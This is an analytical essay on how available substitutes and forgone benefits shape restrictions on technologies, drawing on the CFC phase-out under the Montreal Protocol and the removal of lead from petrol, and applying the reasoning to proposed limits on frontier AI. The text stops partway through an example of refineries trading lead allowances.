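# Available substitutes and forgone benefits as obstacles to restricting frontier AI

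## What a restriction costs, and what a substitute changes

Governments restrict technologies that do harm, but how much people lose as a result varies widely. A restriction is a rule, treaty or enforced norm that bans, caps or delays a technology or some of its uses. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, people kept their refrigerators because other chemicals could do the cooling. If governments banned general anaesthetics, surgeons would have nothing else that does the same work, and patients would lose most of modern surgery for as long as the ban lasted.

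The difference between the two cases is the substitute, meaning a permitted alternative that provides some or all of the restricted technology's benefits. A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment without redesign. Most substitutes require new machinery, retraining or new safety approvals, and this one-time expense is the transition cost. The forgone benefit is a continuing loss, equal to the value of the restricted technology minus the value of the best permitted alternative over the period of the restriction. It ranges from zero, if the substitute is perfect, to the technology's entire value, if there is no substitute.

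Few restrictions cover every use at once. Uses that continue under an exemption or a delay because no adequate substitute is ready are called residual uses. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, set a test for such uses in *Decision IV/25* (United Nations Environment Programme). A use counts as essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. CFC asthma inhalers still had an exemption in 2014.

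### The sum for one actor

Take a single government, or a single firm, deciding whether to accept a restriction. On a purely self-interested reckoning it should accept when

expected harm avoided + compensation > forgone benefit + transition cost

where every term covers the same period and counts only what falls on that actor. Compensation is money, technology or access that others give the actor in return for accepting.

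How much a restriction costs depends heavily on the substitute, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A technology is worth 100 a year to a country, before subtracting the 20 a year in harm it causes. Switching away from it has a one-time cost of 30. The substitutes are harmless, nobody offers compensation, and the restriction lasts ten years.

| | Substitute worth 95 a year | Substitute worth 40 a year |
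|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided, per year | 20 | 20 |
| Forgone benefit, per year | 5 | 60 |
| Balance, per year | +15 | −40 |
| Balance over ten years, after the transition cost | +120 | −430 |

The technology and its harm are the same in both columns. In the left column, the country recovers its transition cost in two years and profits after that. In the right column, it would need more than 43 a year in compensation to agree to the ban. The country breaks even with a substitute worth 83 and gains from the ban with anything better.

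Harm is often a risk, so the result depends heavily on how likely people think it is, and two people who agree on every benefit in the table can still disagree about the restriction. A harm of 20 a year might be a one-in-a-hundred chance, each year, of losing 2,000. Someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand will count the harm as 2 and reject the ban even with the good substitute, while someone who puts it at four in a hundred will count the harm as 80 and accept the ban even with the poor one.

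Governments have made this kind of calculation. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion, in 1985 dollars, and bring benefits of $3,575 billion. Had the country acted alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. For the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, prominent analyses put the costs to the United States far above its benefits, and the country refused to ratify it. Sunstein does not vouch for the figures, and notes that the agency may have had an interest in making the ozone treaty look good. He argues that perceived national costs and benefits largely drove US decisions on both treaties.

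That claim is about what usually happens, and exceptions would be informative. AI Impacts, a research group, set up the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to collect such exceptions, cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall on the actor directly. A decision not to develop or use a technology within reach is called restraint. The project records how much value the actor gave up in each case, which matters because we can learn little about restraint over a valuable technology from restraint over one that was nearly worthless.

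### Why a good restriction can still fail

So far, one country has received all the benefit and suffered all the harm. In this example, two countries share them. The substitute is still worth 95, so a ban forgoes 5 in benefit and avoids 20 in harm each year, leaving aside the transition cost for now. One country makes and sells the technology. Its value capture, the share of the total benefit it can keep for itself, is high, so it would lose 4 of the 5 in forgone benefit. Most of the pollution drifts over the border, so it suffers only 2 of the 20 in harm. Under a ban, its neighbour would lose 1 in benefit and avoid 18 in harm.

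A ban would bring the two countries a combined gain of 15 a year, but the producer refuses it because it would lose 2 while its neighbour gained 17. If the neighbour paid the producer between 2 and 17 a year, both would be better off with the ban. If the producer also has to bear the transition cost of 30 over ten years, the minimum payment rises to 5 a year. Something similar happened with ozone. According to Sunstein, developing countries did not think cuts were justified by their own domestic costs and benefits, and richer countries had to make side-payments.

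Countries may refuse a ban even when their shares are equal. Suppose the two countries are exactly alike and the substitute is somewhat worse, worth 86, so that each loses 7 a year under a ban. Each country's use causes harm of 10, half at home and half in the other country. A country that bans the technology alone gives up 7 to avoid 5 of harm, and ends up 2 worse off. If both ban it, each gives up 7 and avoids 10, a gain of 3. But a country that keeps using the technology while the other bans it avoids 5 of harm and gives up nothing, so each prefers a joint ban to no ban but would gain more if only the other country banned it.

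The economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, describes this as the standard problem with treaties on shared resources: no one can force a country to join, and members can leave, so the agreement has to be worth keeping for each of them. According to *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a few countries should be able to gain a lot by cooperating, but a large number can sustain cooperation only when the gain from it is small.

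Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to AI companies, modelling laboratories that each profit from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research effort, chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, they would take 69 months. One laboratory slowing down by itself achieves much less. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan also leaves customers out of the objective, so the 69-month result does not account for whatever users would lose by waiting.

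A large enough harm can remove the problem. If the harm doubled in the example of the two identical countries, each would spare itself 10 by acting alone and give up 7, so neither would need a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two firms exposed to a common disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back can both be stable.

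Agreements between rivals also require monitoring, a cost that the simple sum omits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns two countries invented payoffs of 2.5 each if both pause AI development and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each about 0.86 at the start. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the time available to respond to a secret advance, and by month 24 the cost is 1.8, more than either would accept. Unequal prospects in a race can hasten or delay the breakdown. The agreement is supportable until month 18.9 if prospects are equal, until month 2.9 if the leading country expects to win 60 percent of the strategic control at stake, and until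 month 25.7 if it expects 45 percent.

### Six properties of a substitute

The figures of 95, 86 and 40 simplify a judgement that is rarely so precise. It depends on six properties of the substitute: its performance, its price, its readiness, the uses it covers, its own hazards, and who owns it.

Performance is how well the substitute does the job, and price is what the user pays for it, including running costs. Together they determine most of the forgone benefit. A refrigerant that cools as well as the restricted one at twice the price may be a worse substitute than one that cools slightly less well at the same price.

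Readiness is how soon a substitute can be used. A substitute that works in a laboratory still needs factories and often a regulator's approval, and a ban that takes effect before it has them either forgoes the technology's full value for some years or leaves some use in place. Coverage is the share of uses the substitute can take over. Methyl bromide, a fumigant that the Montreal Protocol also controls, had one use for which several countries had no alternative. C2ES (2016), an American climate-policy organisation, recounts that the parties put off considering possible non-compliance for that use until two years after their technical panel found that substitutes were available. An average can hide gaps in coverage. A substitute worth 95 overall may be worth 100 to nearly everybody and nothing to a few users, who will fight the ban.

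A substitute's own hazards reduce the harm that a ban avoids. If the substitute worth 95 itself caused harm of 16 a year, the ban would avoid only 4 in harm and give up 5 in benefits. CFCs were once the safer option. Sunstein notes that engineers first used them in refrigerators partly because the alternatives were flammable or dangerously toxic.

Ownership of the substitute changes who bears the cost of a restriction, and can do so without changing the total. In the earlier example, the producer country lost 2 a year. If its firms hold the patents on the substitute and earn an extra 3 a year selling it to a neighboring country, the loss becomes a gain of 1, and before transition costs nobody has to pay it to agree. For a country that must buy the substitute from abroad, the effect is the opposite. India was planning to expand its CFC production when it first resisted the Montreal Protocol,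 according to *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* in Inside Climate News. The treaty came to include both money and shared technology for poorer countries.

The parties' checklist partly overlaps with these six properties. According to UNEP's record of the decision, the technical panel is to weigh environmental acceptability, health effects, economic feasibility, availability and regulatory status. The panel also considers coverage, because it judges one use at a time. The checklist omits ownership, although ownership often determines which governments and firms will support a ban. The six properties can be used to compare CFCs, leaded fuel and asbestos with one another and with AI.

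### What counts as frontier AI, and what a limit on it would forgo

Most current debate about restricting AI concerns general-purpose systems, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. Chatbots that write, translate and program are a familiar example. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the development of more capable ones. The term has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out, though companies accepted similar wording at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes leading models in specialised domains, and sets no fixed threshold because the boundary moves as the technology improves.

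Specialised, or narrow, AI is built for one domain or task, such as forecasting the weather. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as its example. Some systems are hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, but many people would call it a prime example of a specialised system.

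An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, for example by writing a program, running it, reading the errors and trying again. Non-agentic AI, or tool AI, answers, predicts or advises, and leaves people to act. This distinction is separate from the previous one, because a specialised system such as a self-driving car can be an agent, and a general chatbot that only answers questions is still a tool.

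The forgone benefit of restricting frontier AI includes only the benefits the restriction would prevent, though arguments about restriction often count everything AI might do for medicine or economic growth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the strictest proposals available, a halt (an agreed stop to training more capable models) that might last decades. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. It would let people go on using existing AI and exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and accept the loss because they consider the danger so great. Under the agreement, a hospital that relies on a model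 today would keep it but lose the improvement that the next models would have brought.

With invented numbers again, if the permitted models are worth 100 a year and the models unrestricted development would have produced are worth 130, the forgone benefit is 30 a year. If specialised systems can supply 10 of that, the forgone benefit falls to 20.

The baseline of 100 can change over time, and how much it changes depends on how the rule is written. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that systems at least as powerful as today's would probably stay in unrestricted use, and notes that a cap on computing power alone would not stop progress, because developers could still build more capable systems under the cap with better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold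 each year, so they would also restrict research on algorithms. A cap without research limits therefore forgoes less benefit each year as algorithms improve, but it also allows more of the capability that the restriction was meant to hold back.

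## CFCs: a ban eased by chemicals the same firms could sell

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs, and by then DuPont, the largest producer, supported controls and was preparing to sell the replacements. Some people who draw lessons from this history think the treaty succeeded because substitutes already existed, while others think firms developed the substitutes because they expected a treaty. If the first group is right, the case offers little help with a technology that has no substitute yet.

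### Spray cans, then years of delay

When Molina and Rowland published their warning, hairsprays, deodorants and similar aerosols produced about half of worldwide emissions, weighted by harm to ozone. They were also the easiest products to change, since a pump, a roll-on or a can filled with hydrocarbon gas did the same job. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the manufacturer SC Johnson switched to hydrocarbons immediately and advertised the change. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch. American shoppers cut their demand for sprays by more than half within a few years. After the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, US production fell by nearly 95 percent, and Sunstein reports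 that this cost little.

The chemical industry still disputed the science. A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and European aerosol firms denied that alternatives were available while selling CFC-free products in the United States.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foams and industrial solvents. DuPont identified a promising refrigerant, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) resemble CFCs but contain no chlorine. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that manufacturers ended their research programmes around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times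 as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The EPA had proposed a freeze on the remaining uses in 1980, but industry had blocked it. By 1982, American delegates to the international talks were saying that they would not have banned even aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

The United States changed its position in 1983 and asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban. As Sunstein points out, the proposal would have imposed costs on everyone except the United States, which had already paid them. Britain, a large exporter of CFCs, led the public opposition, and the talks stalled.

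### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The following year DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, but still maintained that the chemicals posed no imminent hazard. DuPont and other producers also pledged to phase out production.

Sunstein considers the reasons unclear but thinks public relations played a large part, as did the prospect of selling new products in which American firms had an advantage. DuPont also had little to lose. In 1986 it made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but they accounted for only 2.2 percent of its revenue and 0.9 percent of its staff. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol business to the 1978 ban, and Europe had overtaken the United States in emissions.

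DuPont insisted that as many countries as possible should join, so that production would not move to those that stayed out. One would expect this from a firm planning to sell a more expensive product, since a refrigerant that costs several times as much as CFCs attracts few customers until every producer has to stop selling CFCs. In 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon division, which made its CFCs, spoke of a "billion-pound market" for alternatives. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer whose interests had shaped its government's resistance, came to the same view by about 1990.

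### What was ready in September 1987

The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries to cut CFCs by half by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European one for a freeze. They also had to freeze their use of the three main halons, related chemicals that put out fires, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts, and a fund later helped pay for the change. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined.

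In 1987, an international team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A kilogram of the replacement would therefore have cost roughly $4 to $9. A household refrigerator holds well under a kilogram of refrigerant, so even the higher figure would have added only a few dollars to its price.

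A bigger obstacle was that most of the substitutes weren't ready to sell. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but only two of the 14 that Dugoua lists were in production in 1987, and only one of those on a large scale. Firms still had to learn how to make the others cheaply, test whether they were toxic, and redesign equipment to use them. HFC-134a had neither regulatory approval nor a commercial factory when the world's carmakers jointly announced they would adopt it as soon as they could get it. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom took part in the phase-out, say chemical companies invested long before the treaty required it because of that promise.

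Large cuts in CFC use were possible without new chemicals. The EPA's team found that catching and reusing refrigerants and solvents would cost less than replacing them, and could start sooner. Once engineers had perfected machines for recycling the refrigerant in car air conditioners, firms sold more than $2 billion worth of recovery and recycling equipment within a year. The first cuts were therefore cheap, but eliminating the remaining use looked expensive and uncertain, and in 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFC use.

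### Which came first

Dialogue Earth argues that the technology came before the treaty. DuPont had its leading candidate for a CFC substitute a decade before the treaty, and it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the signing. Congress had dealt first with the uses that already had substitutes and left the others for later. Sunstein also links the shift in industry's position to progress on safe alternatives.

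If that progress was substantial, it should show up in patents. Dugoua counted US patents mentioning any of the 14 candidate substitutes and found few before 1987, with no upward trend. To separate the treaty's effect from a general rise in patenting, Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 other industrial chemicals that had no connection to ozone and had followed a similar trend before 1987. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, a rise of almost 400 percent from a base of 5.4. That method counts a patent several times if it names several substitutes. A second method, which counts each patent once, gives a rise of about 135 percent and is probably more reliable.

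Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987, and that 87 percent of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. This suggests that most firms were not keeping the technology secret until a treaty made it valuable, as some Europeans suspected at the time. If they had been, they would have hurried to patent it before their competitors did, and patents would have jumped in the months after the signing. DuPont and Allied, another American producer, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on a few techniques.

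Public alarm might have driven research even without a treaty, after scientists established in March 1988 that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Dugoua separately examined six substitutes for industrial uses that consumers never see, and patenting rose sharply for almost all of them too. However, the results cannot isolate the effect of the original signing, because they also include the effects of the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992 and of new American law.

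The cost estimates support the same conclusion as the patents. Between 1981, when firms abandoned their research, and 1987, the expected price of substitutes hardly changed, but regulation became much more likely.

For aerosols, substitutes came first, and the 1978 ban mostly confirmed a change that shoppers and companies had already begun. The ban prompted no visible research into uses where CFCs were harder to replace, presumably because it did not cover them. For refrigeration, firms knew of a few plausible molecules and had good reason to think one would work, but they developed products only when a binding rule meant they would have customers. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, called this "a chicken-and-egg situation", since there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people would not regulate without the promise of substitutes.

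Dugoua argues that the treaty escaped this deadlock by starting small. In an invented example, halving a chemical's use costs 20 and avoids 50 in harm, while eliminating the rest costs 80 and avoids another 50. Governments will agree only to the first step. If research prompted by that step cuts the cost of the second to 40, they will agree to that as well. Something like this happened with CFCs. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and added more chemicals to the list. Within about a decade of the signing, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 percent. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

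Starting with a modest cut in CFCs worked partly because chemists knew which kinds of compounds might replace them. A replacement had to resemble a CFC closely enough to behave like one in a machine, which narrowed the search to two families of compounds. A modest first cut in another technology would create the same incentive to find substitutes, but researchers might not know which candidates to try.

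### The American estimate

The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty, with the EPA wanting strong controls and the budget office resisting them. The president's economists were sceptical at first. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), notes for a meeting with the president, compares environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, then explains that a careful look at the data changed the economists' minds. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), notes from a month earlier, aims for a policy whose benefits outweigh its costs and calls the costs of doing nothing "potentially enormous". The Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, by either the EPA's or the industry's estimate.

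The EPA estimated $3,575 billion in benefits against $21 billion in costs, a ratio of about 170 to one. The benefit estimate rests mainly on forecasts of illness. The agency projected more than five million skin cancer deaths and more than 25 million cases of cataracts in the United States by 2165 without controls. It projected that halving CFC use would reduce these to 200,000 and two million. The calculation covers almost two centuries and uses a low discount rate (the yearly markdown on future benefits), so people not yet born account for much of the total.

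Sunstein also presents a rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that stops at 2060 and gives a much smaller return. The benefits are about $1,130 billion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, and the costs are $235 billion, a return of nearly five to one. Leaving out human health, the avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials is worth $459 billion, about twice the costs. The treaty was a good bargain on either estimate, but the ratio of 170 to one reflects the time span as much as the effects of CFCs.

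The forecasts of ozone loss that Sunstein reports explain why the United States wanted a treaty when acting alone would already have paid off.

| Expected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have protected the country for some decades, but growing emissions elsewhere would have undone nearly all of that protection by the end of the century.

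### Montreal and Kyoto compared

Sunstein compares this record with the Kyoto Protocol because both problems involve long-lived gases from many countries, and in both cases rich countries did most of the early damage while later generations face most of the harm. Yet the U.S. Senate backed the ozone treaty unanimously and voted 95 to 0 against the approach taken at Kyoto. European governments also changed position, first urging delay on ozone and later pressing for action on climate. Both outcomes fit Sunstein's argument about national costs and benefits, since influential analyses suggested that Kyoto would leave the United States worse off even if every country complied. They can't both be explained by a general American hostility to treaties or a general European enthusiasm for them.

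One objection is that countries do not act on national totals. A commenter on the paper, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, doubts that such totals help predict much about what the American political system will do. In a published response to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questions cost-benefit analysis and thinks the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems.

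The first objection has force because individual firms can have very different stakes even when the national total is the same. Jehn, in a 2026 blog post about the treaty, notes that CFCs were one chemical among many for their producers, while a fossil fuel company without fossil fuels has hardly anything left. An explanation based on firms' stakes would predict the same outcomes as Sunstein's theory, so the two treaties cannot show which explanation matters more. Sunstein allows that interest groups can lead a government to depart from the national calculation, and he counts the lack of serious industry opposition among the reasons people thought the ozone treaty would be cheap.

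### The uses that held out

The parties added methyl bromide, which farmers used to sterilise soil, to the treaty in 1992. American growers lobbied for a looser exemption than the one already established for essential uses. According to Jehn, they obtained critical-use exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", a phrase vague enough to delay the phase-out by several years. Much of the demand came from crops such as strawberries. Research done before the phase-out suggested that replacing the fumigant would be fairly easy, and Jehn says that it was. The delay was due more to the growers' influence than to any lack of substitutes.

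The treaty's limits do not apply to methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods, and that use has continued. At a meeting of the parties in July 2026, the treaty's technical experts said that concentrations of methyl bromide in the air had stopped falling even though safer, effective alternatives exist (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*). China and New Zealand have cut their consumption sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs. The experts conceded that alternatives are scarcer for quarantine, which targets particular pests, than for routine treatment before shipping.

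The difficulty with halon 1301 is technical. The parties to the Montreal Protocol ended halon production in 1994, two years before that of any other substance. Testing and training with halon had caused 90 percent of emissions, and halon specialists had organised the research needed to stop both. Electronics experts had also shown that water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment. Aircraft engines and cargo holds, however, still depend on recycled halon. The experts expect the supply to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft now in production will need halon for at least 50 years, leaving a gap of roughly four decades.

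The European Union and the United States have approved a possible replacement, 2-BTP, for some uses. Aircraft manufacturers will not commit to it because they want confidence that it will remain available for 12 to 25 years, and it may fall under new restrictions on PFAS, the persistent substances often called "forever chemicals". Several governments at the July meeting were worried that owners are destroying halon that aircraft will later need. If the supply runs out, the parties may have to consider allowing new production of halon, which they banned more than thirty years ago.

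Manufacturers of asthma inhalers had to replace the CFC propellant with HFCs, and they are now looking for propellants that do less damage to the climate. The first inhaler with one of these, HFO-1234ze(E), has gone on sale in Britain, and regulators in Australia, New Zealand and Europe have approved others. Dry powder inhalers need no propellant, but many patients in poorer countries cannot afford them, and even a small price increase can make an inhaler unaffordable. India told the July meeting that patents were keeping its manufacturers from the new propellants.

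### A substitute with its own harm

The first chemicals to replace CFCs were often hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain some chlorine and so still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Governments treated them as a temporary measure and added them to the treaty in 1992. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and seemed to solve the problem, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use grew as they replaced the chemicals the treaty was phasing out.

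The substitutes' warming effect should not have been a complete surprise, since the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and the substitutes were close chemical relatives. They still did less harm to the climate than CFCs. Weight for weight, the common refrigerant CFC-12 warms the climate about 10,200 times as much as carbon dioxide, and HCFC-22, one of its early replacements, about 1,750 times as much. A team led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the ozone treaty would be preventing emissions equal to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Andersen, a member of the team, and colleagues put this at five to six times the reduction the Kyoto Protocol aimed for in its first period.

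In 2009 the same team estimated how continued growth in HFCs would affect the climate. Its results became the scientific basis for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries reduce HFCs in stages, although the chemicals pose almost no threat to the ozone layer. The amendment had 173 ratifications by July 2026. The Ozone Secretariat says that the amendment, combined with more efficient cooling equipment, could avoid up to one degree Celsius of warming by 2100. Atmospheric measurements of one compound, HFC-23, do not match the emissions that countries report, and this discrepancy remains unresolved.

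Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances moved to fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs. For the rest, users switched to entirely different methods, prevented leaks, or gave up products they did not much need.

### The six properties

| Property | At signing in 1987 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Promising on paper, largely untested in machines | Good; many replacement products were more reliable and used less energy |
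| Price | Low for aerosols and recycling; three to five times the CFC price for new chemicals | Total costs to the United States came in below the forecast |
| Readiness | Immediate for aerosols, years away for most cooling | Most of the change took about a decade |
| Coverage | Unknown for many specialised uses | Nearly complete, with aircraft the hardest remaining case |
| Own hazards | Toxicity tests unfinished, climate effects largely ignored | Serious enough to need a further agreement |
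| Ownership | Favourable to DuPont and a few competitors | Favourable to more producers; patents still a burden for some buyers |

When governments signed the treaty, the substitutes for CFCs in cooling compared poorly on price and readiness. This was offset in large part because the firms best placed to obstruct the treaty could expect to sell whatever replaced CFCs, often to the same customers. AI companies facing limits on their most capable models may not have this advantage. The prospect of selling the replacements also gave the CFC firms a reason to favour fluorinated chemicals over methods that used none, and the 2005 scientific assessment of the two treaties found HFCs in applications where environmentally better alternatives were available.

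## Lead in fuel: removed from cars, still used in small aircraft

Oil refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s, and engines in both cars and small aircraft came to depend on it. The United States removed almost all of it from car fuel between 1975 and 1988, and some writers on AI cite unleaded petrol as a precedent. Most small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel in 2026. Cars and small aircraft used the same poisonous additive but had different substitutes available, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much substitutes matter.

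### What the lead did, and what replaced it

An engine gets more power from its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark. Too much compression makes the mixture ignite too early. This is called knocking, and it can wreck the engine. Octane measures a fuel's resistance to knocking, and lead was the cheapest way to raise it. Lead also protected the valve seats, the rings the valves close against, in engines without hardened seats.

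Refiners already knew other ways to raise octane. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, report that isomerisation, which rearranges straight molecules into branched ones that resist knocking, replaced about 40 percent of the octane lost in the final cuts to lead. Additives such as MTBE replaced about a third, and other refining processes most of the rest. All of these cost more than lead. MTBE later contaminated groundwater, and many American states banned it. To prevent valve wear without lead, carmakers fitted hardened valve seats, which most cars built before 1971 lacked.

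### From the catalytic converter to the ban

The EPA first required unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted from model year 1975 to control other pollutants. From July 1974, all but the smallest petrol retailers had to sell unleaded fuel, and cars with converters had to have a filler inlet that only the unleaded nozzle would fit. Owners of older cars kept buying leaded petrol and did not have to convert their cars.

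The EPA also wanted to reduce lead in the air to protect health. From October 1979, after several postponements, large refineries had to keep their average to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon, with a looser limit in the first year for those that made more unleaded petrol. The average covered leaded and unleaded petrol together, so a refinery could comply by making a larger share unleaded, without reducing the lead in its leaded petrol. If half its output was unleaded, the rest could contain 1.0 gram per gallon, and if three-quarters was unleaded, 2.0 grams. In November 1982 the agency began averaging over leaded petrol alone, with a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon, so that total lead would fall as old cars were scrapped.

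Lead use fell more slowly than the agency had expected. In 1982 it forecast that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams in 1988, but by the time it announced tighter limits in March 1985, it had raised that forecast to 35.7 billion (EPA, 1985). About 16 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper. New research had also linked lead to harm at lower blood levels. The agency cut the limit to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and to 0.10 grams in January 1986.

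The EPA stopped at 0.10 grams per gallon because some old cars, trucks and farm machines might still need a little lead to protect their valves. The evidence for this was weak. Engines had worn badly in tests at sustained high speed under heavy load, but the US Army found no detectable increase in valve problems after switching many kinds of vehicle to unleaded petrol in the 1970s. There was no increase in the Postal Service's maintenance records for its heavy trucks either. A complete ban on lead in petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, by which time very little was still being used.

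Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that limits on refineries account for about 36 percent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons, and that drivers replacing old cars account for the rest. This split understates the effect of regulation, since exhaust rules were the only reason the new cars needed unleaded petrol.

### The EPA's costs and benefits

In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the EPA's analysis of the last two cuts, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) used a computer model of the American refining industry to estimate the cost of the rule. They calculated the lowest cost of meeting demand for fuel under the old limit and under the new one, and took the difference. They concluded that refineries could comply with the equipment they already had.

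| Estimate for 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| Net benefit (rounded) | 7,213 |

The agency did not rely on the blood-pressure figure when it set the limits, because the studies behind it had only just appeared. Most of that figure comes from about 5,100 avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. Without that figure, the benefits are still about three times the cost. The estimate for children is probably too low, because it covers only medical treatment and remedial teaching for those with the most lead in their blood, at about $3,500 a child, and leaves out lasting damage.

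These results depend much less on the distant future than the EPA's estimate for CFCs does. Most of the benefits arrive in the same years as the costs, and the analysts used a 10 percent discount rate, which many economists would have thought too high.

Savings on maintenance and fuel come to $1.1 billion, nearly twice the added cost of refining. Motorists as a group would therefore have gained from the change even if lead had been harmless, so they had no net benefit to forgo. Many nevertheless preferred leaded petrol because it was cheaper at the pump. Cutting lead, which corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, would save about $17 in maintenance over 10,000 miles. But a car that does 15 miles to the gallon burns about 670 gallons over that distance, and unleaded petrol cost drivers around seven cents a gallon more, or $47. The extra cost of making it was less than two cents a gallon,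 or $13. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the gap between the pump price difference and the production cost difference to how petrol stations priced the two fuels.

### How refineries traded lead

From 1982 a refinery could exceed the lead limit if another stayed below it by the same amount. Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter. The limit of 1.10 grams a gallon allows each to use 11 million grams of lead. One has modern equipment and can replace a gram of lead for half a cent, while the other would have to spend 1.5 cents. The first cuts its lead to 1.00 gram a gallon and sells the right to use the million grams it has saved, at one cent a gram. The second buys that right and makes petrol with 1.20 grams a gallon.

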